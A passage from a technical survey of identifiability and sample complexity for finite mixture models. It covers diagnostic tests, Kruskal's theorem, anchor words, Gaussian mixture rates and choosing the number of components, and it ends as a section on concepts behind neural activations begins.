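Under both explanations, 23% of patients are positive on both tests, 11% only on the first, 15% only on the second and 51% on neither. The explanations differ in how common the disease is and in which errors the tests make.

With five unknowns and only three free numbers in the two-by-two table, this failure is no surprise. Tests with ten possible results each would seem to be much better, because the table then has 99 free numbers and the model only 37 unknowns. They leave just as much undetermined. Hall and Zhou show that the dependence between the two tests always has the form

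f₁₂(x₁, x₂) − f₁(x₁)f₂(x₂) = w(1 − w)[a₁(x₁) − b₁(x₁)][a₂(x₂) − b₂(x₂)],

where f₁ and f₂ are the distributions of the single tests. The data determine the left side. From it we can read off the shape of the difference between the sick and the healthy on each test, but not its size, because we can double one difference and halve the other. The share w is free as well. So there are two free numbers however detailed the tests are, and the only limit on them is that no probability may become negative.

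A third test removes this freedom. Three tests form three pairs, and each pair gives the product of two unknown sizes, multiplied by w(1 − w). Multiplying two of these products and dividing by the third isolates a single test's size, so all three sizes are known once w is. The dependence among all three tests together then determines w. Hall and Zhou prove that three or more tests determine everything, up to exchanging the names "sick" and "healthy", if no two tests are independent in the pooled data. They also give an estimator whose error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of patients when the test results are bounded.

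The weak point is the assumption that test results are independent within each group. If "sick" covers everything from mild to severe disease, severe cases will tend to score high on every test, so the tests will be correlated among the sick. Hall and Zhou think independence is reasonable when each group is uniform. They add that if unmeasured severity affects the results, the model may not be identifiable however many tests are used, even when the analyst knows how severity is distributed.

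### Kruskal's theorem

Hall and Zhou doubted that their result would extend easily to three or more groups. A theorem that Joseph Kruskal had proved in the 1970s turned out to do most of the work. It concerns three measurements, each with finitely many outcomes, that are independent given one of k labels. For measurement j, let Mⱼ be the matrix whose row i is the distribution of that measurement under label i. The three-way table of probabilities is then

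P(x, y, z) = w₁M₁(1, x)M₂(1, y)M₃(1, z) + … + wₖM₁(k, x)M₂(k, y)M₃(k, z).

The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. This is stricter than ordinary rank, which asks only for some such set. Two identical rows bring the Kruskal rank down to 1, whatever the other rows are. Kruskal's theorem says that if all the weights are positive and the three ranks satisfy

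I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2k + 2,

then the table determines the weights and all three matrices, up to renaming the labels.

To apply it to the patients, take explanation A and add a third test that is positive for 70% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. Writing the sick in the first row, the positive results in the first column and a semicolon between rows, we have

M₁ = [0.9 0.1; 0.1 0.9],  M₂ = [0.8 0.2; 0.2 0.8],  M₃ = [0.7 0.3; 0.2 0.8].

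The two rows of each matrix differ, so each matrix has Kruskal rank 2. The ranks sum to 6, the minimum required for two labels. If one test had the same distribution in both groups, its matrix would have Kruskal rank 1 and the condition would fail. It should fail, because that test would give no information about the disease, and the two remaining tests would be too few.

For matrices that have an inverse, as these do, we can carry out the recovery by hand. Let T be the table of the first two tests for all patients, and T₊ the part of it contributed by patients who are positive on the third:

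T = [0.23 0.11; 0.15 0.51],  T₊ = [0.154 0.049; 0.042 0.105].

Let W be the diagonal matrix of the weights and D the diagonal matrix with entries 0.7 and 0.2. Then T = M₁ᵀWM₂ and T₊ = M₁ᵀWDM₂, so in the product of T₊ with the inverse of T both W and M₂ cancel:

T₊T⁻¹ = M₁ᵀD(M₁ᵀ)⁻¹ = [0.70625 −0.05625; 0.05625 0.19375].

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0.7 and 0.2, the rates of positive results on the third test. Its eigenvectors, scaled to sum to one, are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which are the rows of M₁. The weights and M₂ then follow from T. Explanation B would require eigenvectors (0.76, 0.24) and (0.06, 0.94), so the third test rules it out.

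Kruskal's condition also allows a strong measurement to make up for a weak one. With four labels, the ranks must sum to at least 10, so if two measurements have rank 4, the third needs only rank 2, which is possible with just two outcomes.

### Many yes-or-no measurements

Surveys, medical checklists and tests for identifying bacteria often consist of many yes-or-no items. With three labels, each item has rank at most 2, so the ranks of three items sum to at most 6, below the 8 that Kruskal's theorem requires. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, solve this by grouping the items into three blocks and treating each block as one measurement. A block of m items has 2ᵐ possible answers. If the items are independent given the label, so are the blocks.

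Allman and colleagues show that, except for a set of parameter values of measure zero, a block with q possible answers has Kruskal rank k or q, whichever is smaller. It follows that a mixture with k labels is generically identifiable from

2⌈log₂ k⌉ + 1

yes-or-no items, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For four labels this gives five items, in two blocks of two and one block of one, and the ranks are 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. A thousand labels need only 21 items. Counting unknowns shows that fewer than 14 could never be enough for a thousand labels, so the formula is within a factor of two of the best possible there.

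Counting unknowns can't replace the theorem, because a model can have fewer unknowns than the table of answers has free numbers and still not be identifiable. Allman and colleagues cite a model of Goodman's with three labels and four yes-or-no items. It has 14 unknowns, and its table has 15 free numbers. But the tables that the model can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter values produce each typical table. The formula requires five items in this case.

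This seems to contradict older work. Teicher showed in 1967 that mixtures of products are identifiable exactly when the mixtures of their single measurements are. A single yes-or-no item is like a coin tossed once, so its mixtures are not identifiable, and by Teicher's result neither are mixtures of products of any number of such items. Researchers still kept fitting these models for decades and usually got sensible answers.

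Both results are correct. Teicher's concerns identifiability at every parameter value, and it fails at some of them. Suppose two groups answer 21 questions and differ on only two of them. The other 19 answers give no information about the group, so the analyst again can't tell explanation A from explanation B. Such failures require exact equalities between probabilities, so the parameter values where they occur form a set of measure zero. Allman and colleagues conclude that generic identifiability is generally enough for data analysis. Their theorem still holds when the analyst fixes the weights in advance, for example at 1/k each. This needed a separate argument because the parameter values with equal weights also form a set of measure zero.

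Tahmasebi, Motahari and Maddah-Ali (2018), in *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures*, object that exact equalities are normal in some fields. In population genetics, most positions in the genome have the same distribution in every subpopulation, and only a few help to tell the subpopulations apart. The true parameters then lie in the set of exceptions that a generic result ignores. For yes-or-no items, they prove that the mixture is always identifiable if at least 2k − 1 items have a different probability of "yes" under every label. With 2k − 2 such items, there are counterexamples. For a thousand labels, this guarantee requires 1,999 such items, whereas the logarithmic formula requires 21 items. An analyst who expects many irrelevant items should therefore count only the informative ones before relying on the logarithmic formula.

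Allman and colleagues prove that three continuous measurements are enough for any number of labels, with no exceptional set, if the k component distributions are linearly independent for each measurement. The proof divides each measurement into intervals and applies Kruskal's theorem to the resulting table. *Rates of Convergence of Maximum Smoothed Log-Likelihood Estimators for Semi-Parametric Multivariate Mixtures* (2025) still adopts linear independence as the standard assumption for such models.

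The data can be used to check whether the components are linearly independent, even though the components are unknown. The rank of a pair of measurements is the smallest number of products g(x)h(y) that add up to their joint distribution, where g and h may be negative. Allman and colleagues show that the rank equals k exactly when the components are linearly independent on both measurements. An analyst can therefore estimate the rank of each pair before fitting a model, although Allman and colleagues warn that this test may be hard to carry out. For two labels, the condition that the rank equals k reduces to Hall and Zhou's requirement that the two measurements be dependent.

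The three measurements can come from a single sequence of observations. In a hidden Markov model, a hidden state changes from step to step and each state produces an observation. Given the present state, the earlier observations, the present one and the later ones are independent of one another, so they can serve as the three measurements. By the formula in Allman and colleagues, a model with ten hidden states is generically identifiable from 19 consecutive observations if each observation has two possible values, and from three if each has ten.

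### Groups of draws that share a label

Sometimes the numbers that share a label are repeated draws of the same quantity, like tosses of one coin. Vandermeulen and Scott (2016), in *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models*, study such groups without assuming anything about the components, which could be distributions over numbers, words or pictures. They prove that 2k − 1 draws per group identify any mixture among those with at most k components, and that 2k draws also rule out mixtures with more components. Neither number can be lowered. Binomial mixtures require the same numbers of draws, so allowing components of unknown shape does not increase the number needed.

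A short argument shows why 2k − 1 draws are enough. As with coins, we need only show that the distributions of a whole group of draws are linearly independent for any set of up to 2k different components. Give every possible outcome a score, chosen so that the components have different average scores m₁, m₂, and so on. Suppose that some combination of the group distributions, with coefficients c₁, c₂, …, is zero. Averaging the product of the scores of the first j draws gives

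c₁m₁ʲ + c₂m₂ʲ + … = 0

for every j from 0 to 2k − 1. These are 2k equations for at most 2k unknown coefficients, and because the average scores all differ, the only solution is that every coefficient is zero.

Knowing something about the components reduces the number of draws.

| What is known about the components | Draws per group if there are at most k components | Draws per group to rule out more components as well |
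|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2k − 1 | 2k |
| Linearly independent | 3 | 4 |
| Jointly irreducible | 2 | 2 |

(Joint irreducibility is a stronger form of linear independence, and anchor words are the best-known way to get it.)

Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, cover the cases between the first two rows. If every set of s components is linearly independent, then (2k − 1)/(s − 1) draws, rounded up, are enough. With ten components (k = 10), that is 19 draws when s = 2, 7 when s = 4, and 3 when s = 10.

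The main example is a collection of documents, each on a single topic, where a topic is a distribution over words. Identifying fifty arbitrary topics would require 99 words per document. To make estimation easier, an analyst might first sort the vocabulary into 12 classes of similar words. Fifty topics over 12 classes cannot be linearly independent, but if the topics are in general position, any 12 of them are, and nine words per document are enough. However, two real topics could use the word classes in identical proportions. They would then not be in general position, and no number of words could separate them.

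*Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020) gives an estimator that converges to the true continuous components whenever the mixture is identifiable.

Grouped draws are plausible when one object is measured repeatedly under the same conditions, but not when the draws influence each other, as consecutive words in a sentence do. Under the model, the scores of two draws from the same group can't be negatively correlated, whatever scoring we choose, because all the correlation comes from the shared label. A clear negative correlation therefore rules out the model, as does a difference in distribution between the first draw and the last.

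### Pure regions and anchor words

Two measurements weren't enough in the medical example because the sizes of the differences could vary, limited only by the rule that probabilities can't be negative. Sometimes that rule leaves only one solution. If some outcome is impossible under all labels but one, any change to the components may make a probability negative.

The best-known case comes from topic models. A word is an anchor word of a topic if it has positive probability under that topic and zero probability under all others. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) suggests "gunshot" as an anchor word for crime and "Nasdaq" for finance in a collection of news articles. Suppose these are the only two topics, they are equally common, and we keep just three words.

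| | gunshot | Nasdaq | report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Finance | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If we draw two words from each article, the distribution of the second word depends on the first. If the first word is "gunshot", the article is about crime, so the second word has the distribution (0.4, 0, 0.6). After "Nasdaq", the distribution is (0, 0.6, 0.4). After "report", it is (0.24, 0.24, 0.52), which is 60% of the first distribution plus 40% of the second. The distributions for the anchor words are the corners, and the distribution for every other word lies between them.

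*Interactive Topic Modeling with Anchor Words* (2019) describes an algorithm that uses this in reverse. It finds k words whose lists enclose all the others, writes every other list as a weighted average of these corner lists, and applies Bayes' rule to turn the weights into topics. In the example, "report" makes up half of all words, and 60% of its uses belong to crime. "Report" in crime articles therefore accounts for 0.3 of all words, and "gunshot" accounts for 0.2. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives the crime topic's proportions of 0.6 and 0.4. The method also works when articles mix several topics, although the corner lists are then no longer the topics themselves.

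The general condition is joint irreducibility, which means that every weighted sum of the components that is a probability distribution has no negative weights. Two coins that land heads with probability 0.7 and 0.3 fail this condition, because 1.5 times the first distribution minus 0.5 times the second is the distribution of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. Two coins are jointly irreducible only if one always lands heads and the other always lands tails. But components with no pure region can also be jointly irreducible, such as two normal distributions with equal variance and different means. Each density becomes arbitrarily large relative to the other in one of the tails, so subtracting any positive multiple of one from any multiple of the other gives a negative value somewhere.

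Vandermeulen and Scott prove that two draws per group are enough under this condition, and that two draws also rule out mixtures with more components. Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos (2016), in *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling*, likewise use only pairs of words and replace anchor words with a much milder condition. They argue that methods based on triples of words need statistics that are hard to estimate reliably.

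Few words in real texts appear in only one topic, so it is hard to know whether a word is an anchor. "Gunshot", for example, can appear in an article about the share price of an arms maker. In *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) argue that anchor conditions and irreducibility generally can't be tested directly from unlabeled data, because they are statements about components that nobody observes. A failure can still show up in the data, for instance if no k lists enclose all the others, but a good fit does not prove that the probabilities really are zero.

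### Several mixtures of the same components

Kanamori and colleagues propose a structure that is easier to check. They assume access to several populations that contain the same components in different, unknown proportions. Each component must have at least one pair of measurements that are independent within it.

Suppose two hospitals use the first two tests from explanation A. At one, 30% of patients are sick, and at the other 60% are, but neither hospital knows its own rate. Call the two distributions of test results U₁ and U₂, and consider the combinations rU₁ + (1 − r)U₂, where r may be negative or greater than one. Each combination contains β of the sick component and 1 − β of the healthy one. By Hall and Zhou's formula, the dependence between the tests in this combination is proportional to β(1 − β), so it is zero only when β is 0 or 1. The analyst can try different values of r until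 the tests become independent. At r = 2 the combination is 2U₁ − U₂, which is the healthy component, and r = −4/3 gives the sick one.

Two tests are enough here, though not at a single hospital, because the hospital acts as a third measurement that is independent of the tests given the disease. The theorem of Kanamori and colleagues is more general than this example because it allows the other measurements within a component to depend on each other in any way. It requires at least as many populations as components, proportions that differ enough for the populations not to be redundant, and enough variety among the components' distributions on the chosen pair. It also requires that components with dependent measurements never happen to cancel and produce an independent pair.

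In practice, they measure how far each combination is from independence and look for the combinations with the smallest distance. They can then repeat the measurement on held-out data. A large distance shows that the candidate lacks the required structure. A small one is consistent with the assumption but doesn't prove that the hidden component was independent. In their comparisons on flow-cytometry data, which record several properties of individual cells, the method recovered components better than clustering and matrix factorization did.

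### Clusters that are far apart

When each individual is measured once, there is only one population, and the components' family is unknown, the only remaining way to recover the components is to use the distance between them. Aragam and colleagues give conditions under which this works, assuming that the number of components k is known. They proceed as follows.

1. Approximate the data distribution by a mixture of many more than k normal pieces.
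2. Measure the distance between each pair of pieces. They use the Hellinger distance, which is zero for identical distributions and reaches its maximum for distributions that do not overlap.
3. Merge the closest pieces step by step (single-linkage clustering) until k groups are left.
4. Treat each group of pieces as one component.

The groups converge to the true components as the number of pieces grows, provided two conditions hold. First, one must be able to sort the pieces of the best approximation into the true components. Second, the distance between any two components must be more than four times the width of the widest component, where a component's width is the largest distance between its pieces. With a small change, the proof works for any factor above two.

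Aragam and colleagues call this separation condition quite weak, and it does allow two components to have the same mean if their spreads differ enough. But the Hellinger distance has a maximum, and a component can never be wider than a quarter of it. With three normal bumps of standard deviation 1, one of them far from the other two, the two nearby bumps can count as a single component only if their centers are at most about 0.7 apart, or about 1.5 with the better constant. In the opening example they were 5 apart, so the theorem doesn't cover any of the three groupings. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a real cluster with a more irregular shape may still be recoverable, though this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

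The sorting condition fails when two components share a piece. Aragam and colleagues construct a mixture of three normal distributions in which two components each contain one narrow piece and half of a wide one. The approximation contains the wide piece only once, so no grouping can assign it to both components.

### Choosing a structure

It makes sense to look first at how the data were collected, because repeated draws and extra measurements give identifiability guarantees without unusual assumptions about the components. Pure regions and wide gaps are worth considering when no new data can be collected. The table lists the sign to look for in each case.

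| Structure to look for | What it offers | Sign that it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more measurements that are independent given the label | Any number of components, if they are linearly independent on each measurement | Measurements stay correlated inside the fitted groups, or larger samples keep calling for more groups |
| Many yes-or-no items | Generic identifiability from 2⌈log₂ k⌉ + 1 items | Most items have the same distribution in every group, so few of them count |
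| Repeated draws with a shared label | Any components from 2k − 1 draws, and often from 3 | Early and late draws differ, or two draws are negatively correlated |
| Anchor words or other pure regions | Recovery from pairs of draws | No k outcomes enclose the rest, or known examples show the "pure" outcome under other labels |
| Several populations with different weights | Recovery from two measurements that are independent within each component | The populations look alike, or no combination of them passes the independence check on new data |
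| Clusters that are far apart | Recovery from a single measurement | The merging distances rise smoothly, with no jump to show where to stop |

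## Estimating how much data an identifiable mixture needs

Finite mixtures of normals are identifiable, but *Disentangling Gaussians* (Kalai, Moitra and Valiant) points out that the classical analysis gives no bound on how fast the estimates improve with more data. The improvement could be exponentially slow even for two normals on a line. Two quite different sets of components can produce nearly the same distribution, with the same mean, the same variance and sometimes several more matching moments. The distributions then differ only slightly in some high moment, and high moments are hard to estimate from samples because a few extreme observations dominate the average.

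### One normal or two

N(μ, σ²) denotes the normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². We compare an equal mixture of N(e, 1) and N(−e, 1) with the single normal N(0, 1 + e²). An observation from the mixture is z + e or z − e, where z is standard normal. The odd powers of e cancel when we expand the fourth power of this observation and average. Since z² averages 1 and z⁴ averages 3, the mixture's fourth moment is 3 + 6e² + e⁴. The fourth moment of a normal with mean zero is three times the square of its variance, which is 3(1 + e²)² for the single normal.

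| Average of | x | x² | x³ | x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture | 0 | 1 + e² | 0 | 3 + 6e² + e⁴ |
| Single normal | 0 | 1 + e² | 0 | 3 + 6e² + 3e⁴ |

The first three moments agree, and the fourth differs by 2e⁴. The histogram doesn't help either, because the mixture has only one peak when e is at most 1.

An analyst who doesn't know the variance can't use the fourth moment by itself, since a slightly larger variance would also raise it. Subtracting three times the square of the second moment solves this. The result is zero for every normal with mean zero and −2e⁴ for the mixture. In a sample of n draws from the single normal, it has a standard error of about (1 + e²)²√(24/n). Setting this equal to 2e⁴ gives

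n = 6(1 + e²)⁴/e⁸,

which is about 3,750 draws for e = 0.5 and 620 million for e = 0.1. At that point the gap is only one standard error, and a gap of two takes four times as many draws. A cleverer test would hardly help. Even the best use of the whole curve only brings the 3,750 down to about 3,400. For e = 0.1, the heights of the two curves at the center differ by one part in 40,000.

Suppose instead that we know each component has variance 1. The only single normal left to rule out is N(0, 1), and the mixture's variance exceeds 1 by e². With n draws from N(0, 1), the standard error of the estimated variance is √(2/n), so the gap equals one standard error when n = 2/e⁴, which is 32 draws for e = 0.5 and 20,000 for e = 0.1. Knowing the component variance therefore reduces the number of draws needed at e = 0.1 by a factor of about 30,000.

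Le, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Limits of Parameter Estimation in Strongly Identifiable Mixture Models*, trace the difference to the heat equation, which the normal density satisfies. Moving half of a normal component left by e and the other half right by e has the same effect on the curve, to leading order, as raising the variance by e². If the variance is free, it can therefore absorb the spread between two means, and two components can be distinguished from one only at the next order of the expansion.

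### How the cost grows as components get closer

In 1995 Chen published a general rate for mixtures whose components come from a known smooth family and differ in one parameter. When the number of components is uncertain, the error in estimating the mixing distribution H shrinks like n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) in ordinary problems, so halving the error takes 16 times the data instead of four. The rate is slower because, as in the example with known variance, components at distance e from the center change the distribution by an amount proportional to e². This change becomes detectable once e² exceeds roughly 1/√n, which means e exceeds roughly n^(−1/4).

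Heinrich and Kahn (2015), in *Optimal rates for finite mixture estimation*, found an error in Chen's proof, which had overlooked that different components can converge to the same point. The n^(−1/4) rate is correct for comparing nearby mixtures with one fixed mixture, such as a single normal. It is too optimistic for comparing two nearby mixtures with each other. Their example has the following form, where the locations are the means of normals with variance 1:

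- half the weight at −0.2 and half at 0.2
- 80% of the weight at −0.1 and 20% at 0.4

These are the two bags of coins that two tosses could not separate, with 0.5 subtracted from every bias. Their first two moments again match, and their third moments differ by 0.012. A calculation like the one above shows that it takes about 42,000 draws for this difference to equal one standard error. Halving all the locations multiplies that number by 64.

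In general, Heinrich and Kahn prove that near a mixture with m₀ components, the best possible rate for estimating a mixture with up to m components is

n^(−1/(4(m − m₀) + 2)).

When two components nearly merge into one, the error in estimating them from n draws shrinks as n^(−1/6). Three components within a distance δ of each other require about δ^(−10) draws, so moving them ten times closer multiplies the number of draws needed by ten billion.

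These rates are guarantees that hold for all mixtures in a neighborhood. For any single fixed mixture, Heinrich and Kahn construct an estimator whose error eventually shrinks like 1/√n. But the error shrinks this fast only once the sample is large enough to separate the components, which may require far more data than any real sample contains. Two papers can therefore report a fast and a slow rate for the same model and both be right.

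Estimation takes more data when the variances are unknown. *Uniform Convergence Rates for Maximum Likelihood Estimation under Two-Component Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) reports Wu and Yang's result that, if the normals share one unknown variance, the best rate for K components is n^(−1/(4K)). For two components, the amount of data needed therefore grows as δ^(−8), the same power as in the first calculation.

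If each component has its own unknown variance, the first five moments may not be enough to determine even two normals. Pearson ran into this with the crabs. His equations left two acceptable mixtures, and he chose the one whose sixth moment was closer to the data. Hardt and Price (2014), in *Tight Bounds for Learning a Mixture of Two Gaussians*, give a pair of this kind:

½N(−1, 1) + ½N(1, 2) and 0.297N(−1.226, 0.610) + 0.703N(0.517, 2.396).

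Up to rounding, these two mixtures have the same first five moments, but their sixth moments are 203.5 and about 211. Adding the same amount to every component's variance spreads out both mixtures without changing the difference between their sixth moments. With 9 added to each variance, the component means of the first mixture are still about 0.6 standard deviations apart, but telling the two mixtures apart takes almost 30 million draws.

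Hardt and Price prove that, in the worst case, on the order of ε^(−12) draws are necessary and sufficient to estimate the two normals in a mixture to within a fraction ε of the overall standard deviation. If the means are at least about one standard deviation apart, on the order of ε^(−2) draws suffice, as in ordinary estimation. In d dimensions, the worst-case number of draws grows only by a factor of about log d.

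### Crowded and isolated components

The difficulty of estimating a mixture depends on more than the smallest gap between its means. *Pair Correlation Factor and the Sample Complexity of Gaussian Mixtures* (Aryan, 2025) studies mixtures of normals with variance 1 and equal, known weights. For each mean, Aryan multiplies its distances to all the other means. The smaller the product, the more data that mean requires. If the close means come in isolated pairs at distance δ, about δ^(−4) draws are enough, however many pairs there are, but the bound rises to δ^(−6) for groups of three.

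The powers are more useful than the bounds themselves, which contain very large constants. For three components with nearly equal means, the constant in Aryan's bound exceeds two billion.

The table collects the powers for components at distance δ, measured in component standard deviations.

| Close components | What the analyst knows | Draws needed, up to a constant | Increase when δ halves | Result from |
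|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Variance and equal weights | δ^(−4) | 16-fold | Aryan |
| Two | Variance | δ^(−6) | 64-fold | Heinrich and Kahn |
| Two | That the variances are equal | δ^(−8) | 256-fold | Wu and Yang |
| Two | Only that both are normal | δ^(−12) | 4,096-fold | Hardt and Price |
| Three | Variance and equal weights | δ^(−6) | 64-fold | Aryan |
| Three | Variance | δ^(−10) | 1,024-fold | Heinrich and Kahn |

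Components crowded into one region need not slow estimation in the rest of the mixture. Le, Nguyen and colleagues proved this in *Characterizing Heterogeneous Rates in Finite Mixture Estimation via Partial Optimal Transport* (September 2026) for maximum likelihood, the standard method, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable. Where one fitted component matches one true component, the error shrinks like 1/√n. Where all the surplus components gather in one place, the error there shrinks at the slower rate found by Heinrich and Kahn. The analyst needs only an upper limit on the number of components, and the parameters can have any fixed dimension. However, the theorem requires a stronger form of identifiability, which normals with unknown variances lack because of the heat equation.

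Under a similar condition, Le, Pham and colleagues (October 2026) find the distribution of the error when the fitted model has more components than the true one. The error is of order n^(−1/4) and generally does not follow a normal curve, so the usual "estimate plus or minus two standard errors" can mislead. They propose simulating much smaller data sets from the fitted mixture, refitting each one, and rescaling the spread of the results. They prove that this works if the size of the simulated sets grows without limit but shrinks toward zero as a fraction of n.

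### Many components

The amount of data needed also depends on the number of components k. In *Settling the Polynomial Learnability of Mixtures of Gaussians*, Moitra and Valiant (2010) gave an algorithm for mixtures of normals in any dimension. For a fixed k, the amount of data it needs is a power of the desired accuracy and of the dimension. The power grows with k, and they proved that no algorithm can avoid an exponential dependence on k.

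Moitra and Valiant's proof relies on the fact that a mixture of normals with variance 1 can closely approximate N(0, 2). For example, eleven such normals can be centered at the whole numbers from −5 to 5, with weights proportional to the height of the standard normal curve at each center. This mixture matches N(0, 2) to about one part in 10,000 over the bulk of the distribution, and distinguishing the two takes nearly 200 million draws. The proof uses a finer grid and adds the same extra components to both mixtures, so that no component has a negligible weight. For large k, the distance between the two mixtures is then at most of order e^(−k/30).

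This is a worst case with heavily overlapping components, so it doesn't mean that a hundred well-separated clusters are hard to find. But when components overlap, even a moderate number of them can require an impractical amount of data. Hardt and Price show that learning both the means and the variances of k normals can require on the order of ε^(−(6k − 2)) draws. For five components and an accuracy of 0.1, that is 10²⁸ draws, up to a constant factor.

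When the shapes of a mixture's components are unknown, the sample size needed to estimate them to within error ε can grow faster than any fixed power of 1/ε. Aragam and Tai (2022), in *Tight Bounds on the Hardness of Learning Simple Nonparametric Mixtures*, show that for a simple class of two-component mixtures, it grows like 1/ε raised to a multiple of log log(1/ε), which is still slower than exponential growth.

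### Choosing the number of components

So far the analyst has known the number of components, or at least an upper limit. An analyst who has to estimate the number from the data can't choose it by likelihood alone, because adding a component never makes the best fit worse.

Heinrich and Kahn choose the smallest number of components whose best fit is within sampling error of the data. If the component family is correct, this rule gives the right number with enough data, and tends to give too few with less. With a million draws from the equal mixture with e = 0.1 and unknown variance, the sensible answer is one component, since no method could reliably detect the second.

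A Bayesian analysis can put a prior on the number of components. Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, compare this with the Dirichlet process mixture, a popular model in which the number of groups can grow with the sample. A parameter α controls the growth. With α = 1, the prior expected number of groups is about 7.5 for 1,000 observations and 14.4 for a million.

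If the data come from a fixed number of components and the component family is correct, a model with a prior on the number of components recovers the true number in large samples. A Dirichlet process mixture with a fixed α does not converge to that number, although later work obtained convergence in some models by giving α its own prior. In simulations, Chaumeny and colleagues found that the Dirichlet process overestimates the number only to a limited degree, and that a good choice of summary may correct this. The two approaches often gave similar results.

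Another method is to deliberately fit too many components and discard the empty ones. One can also avoid choosing the number of components by letting H be any distribution, as Li and colleagues do for logistic regressions. The log-likelihood is then concave in H, so any local maximum is also a global maximum, although it is generally not concave in the locations of a finite list of components. This approach is better suited to prediction than to counting groups.

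### When the component shape is slightly wrong

If the component family is wrong, more data can make the estimated number of components worse. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, consider data from a distribution that finite mixtures from the chosen family can approximate as closely as we like but never match exactly. They prove that, under mild conditions that normal components satisfy, the posterior probability of any particular number of components goes to zero as the sample grows.

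The proof has two steps. As the sample grows, the fitted distribution gets arbitrarily close to the true one. But for any fixed k, every mixture with at most k components is at least some minimum distance from the true distribution, so the number of components must keep growing.

With enough data, a model selection rule can favor an extra component that only corrects a slight error in the shape of another. Suppose an extra normal component of this kind raises the log-likelihood by only 0.0001 per observation. The Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for choosing between models, applies a penalty of ½ log n for each parameter, or 1.5 log n for the new component's mean, variance and weight. At 10,000 observations, the gain is 1 and the penalty is about 14, so the criterion favors the model without the extra component. The gain exceeds the penalty once there are more than about 180,000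 observations.

Cai and colleagues tested the effect on samples of 50 to 10,000 observations. The analysis settled on the correct number of components when the data came from one or two normals, but its estimate kept growing as the sample grew when the data came from one or two Laplace distributions. We should expect this because a Laplace distribution is a continuous mixture of normals with the same center and different variances. Contaminating a mixture of two normals with 1% Laplace data was enough to produce the same growth.

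In their analysis of gene activity in 3,008 mouse brain cells, a subset of 100 cells gave the accepted number of cell types, but larger subsets gave larger numbers. Setting an upper limit on the number doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate then typically ends up at the limit.

*Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) recommends such models but includes a warning about the same behavior. Chaumeny and colleagues are less worried in practice. They also found considerable overestimation with the wrong family, but the resulting clusters were often still interpretable.

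An analyst can allow for imperfect shapes by modeling each cluster as a small mixture, as Green suggests, with a prior that keeps the pieces of one cluster close together and different clusters apart. Cai and colleagues note that nobody has worked out how the estimated number of clusters behaves in such models as the sample grows.

It also helps to refit the model to nested subsets of the data and plot the estimated number of components against the sample size. If the number climbs steadily, the new components may be correcting the shape of old ones, or they may be real components that were too close to separate in a smaller sample. A new component that shares a center with an old one and differs only in spread is probably correcting its shape.

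### Signs of weak identification

A flat likelihood is the most direct sign of too little data. It can be found by fixing one quantity, such as the distance between two means, at a series of values, refitting everything else each time, and recording the best log-likelihood. In the first example with e = 0.5 and 1,000 draws, the true mixture's log-likelihood is on average only about 0.15 higher than that of the single normal. A conventional 95% interval includes every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, so it would usually include a distance of zero. Standard errors based on the curvature at the maximum can miss this because they reflect only the likelihood's shape near that point.

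Several distant optima can be another sign. Most programs fit mixtures with the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating the labels and updating the parameters, and can stop at a local peak. If a second solution has a much lower likelihood, the algorithm stopped at a poor local peak, and more starting points will help. If two very different solutions have nearly equal likelihoods, as Pearson's did, the data are not enough to tell them apart. One should also refit the model to resampled data, because Grün and Leisch's regression example showed that repeated fits to a single sample can agree by luck.

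We can see a trade-off between weights and locations by plotting one against the other across the resampled fits. Suppose two components of known variance have locations −a and b and an overall mean of zero. The weight on b must then be a/(a + b), and the locations contribute ab to the overall variance. Data that determine only the mean and variance therefore leave a curve of solutions with the same product ab. The two mixtures from Heinrich and Kahn's example lie on one such curve, at a = b = 0.2 and at a = 0.1, b = 0.4. Fits scattered along a curve like this show that the sample does not determine the third moment well enough to choose between the solutions. A report that "20% of the population is strongly affected" then describes only one of the solutions the data allow.

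The best remedy is usually a better measurement. Heinrich and Kahn advise experimenters to choose measurements that put the peaks far apart, even if this means collecting fewer observations. For three close components of known variance, doubling the distances between them helps as much as collecting about a thousand times more data. A reliable outside estimate of the component variance also helps, as does a second measurement that depends on the same hidden label.

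When none of these is available, it may still be possible to estimate the overall distribution, which is enough for predicting new observations. Hardt and Price cite methods that estimate the distribution of a mixture of two normals to accuracy ε from roughly ε^(−2) draws, however close the components are.

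## Describing concepts that produce activations by chance

Statisticians proved the identifiability of normal mixtures, sparse dictionaries and independent components in separate literatures, using arguments that look unrelated. Squires and Ravikumar derive all three results from one theorem, which also covers concepts that determine only the probability of each activation vector. The theorem extends an earlier theory in which the concepts determine the activation vector exactly, and the main idea is easier to see in that simpler case.

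### Translating between two exact models

Suppose that a concept C is a single number with a standard normal distribution, and that the activation is Z = g(C), where g is an unknown function that never gives two concept values the same activation. One analyst finds a function g that reproduces the distribution of Z. Another finds a different function, g′, that reproduces it too. To compare their concepts, take a value c from the first model, compute its activation g(c), and look up the concept value that the second model assigns to this activation:

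τ(c) = g′⁻¹(g(c)).

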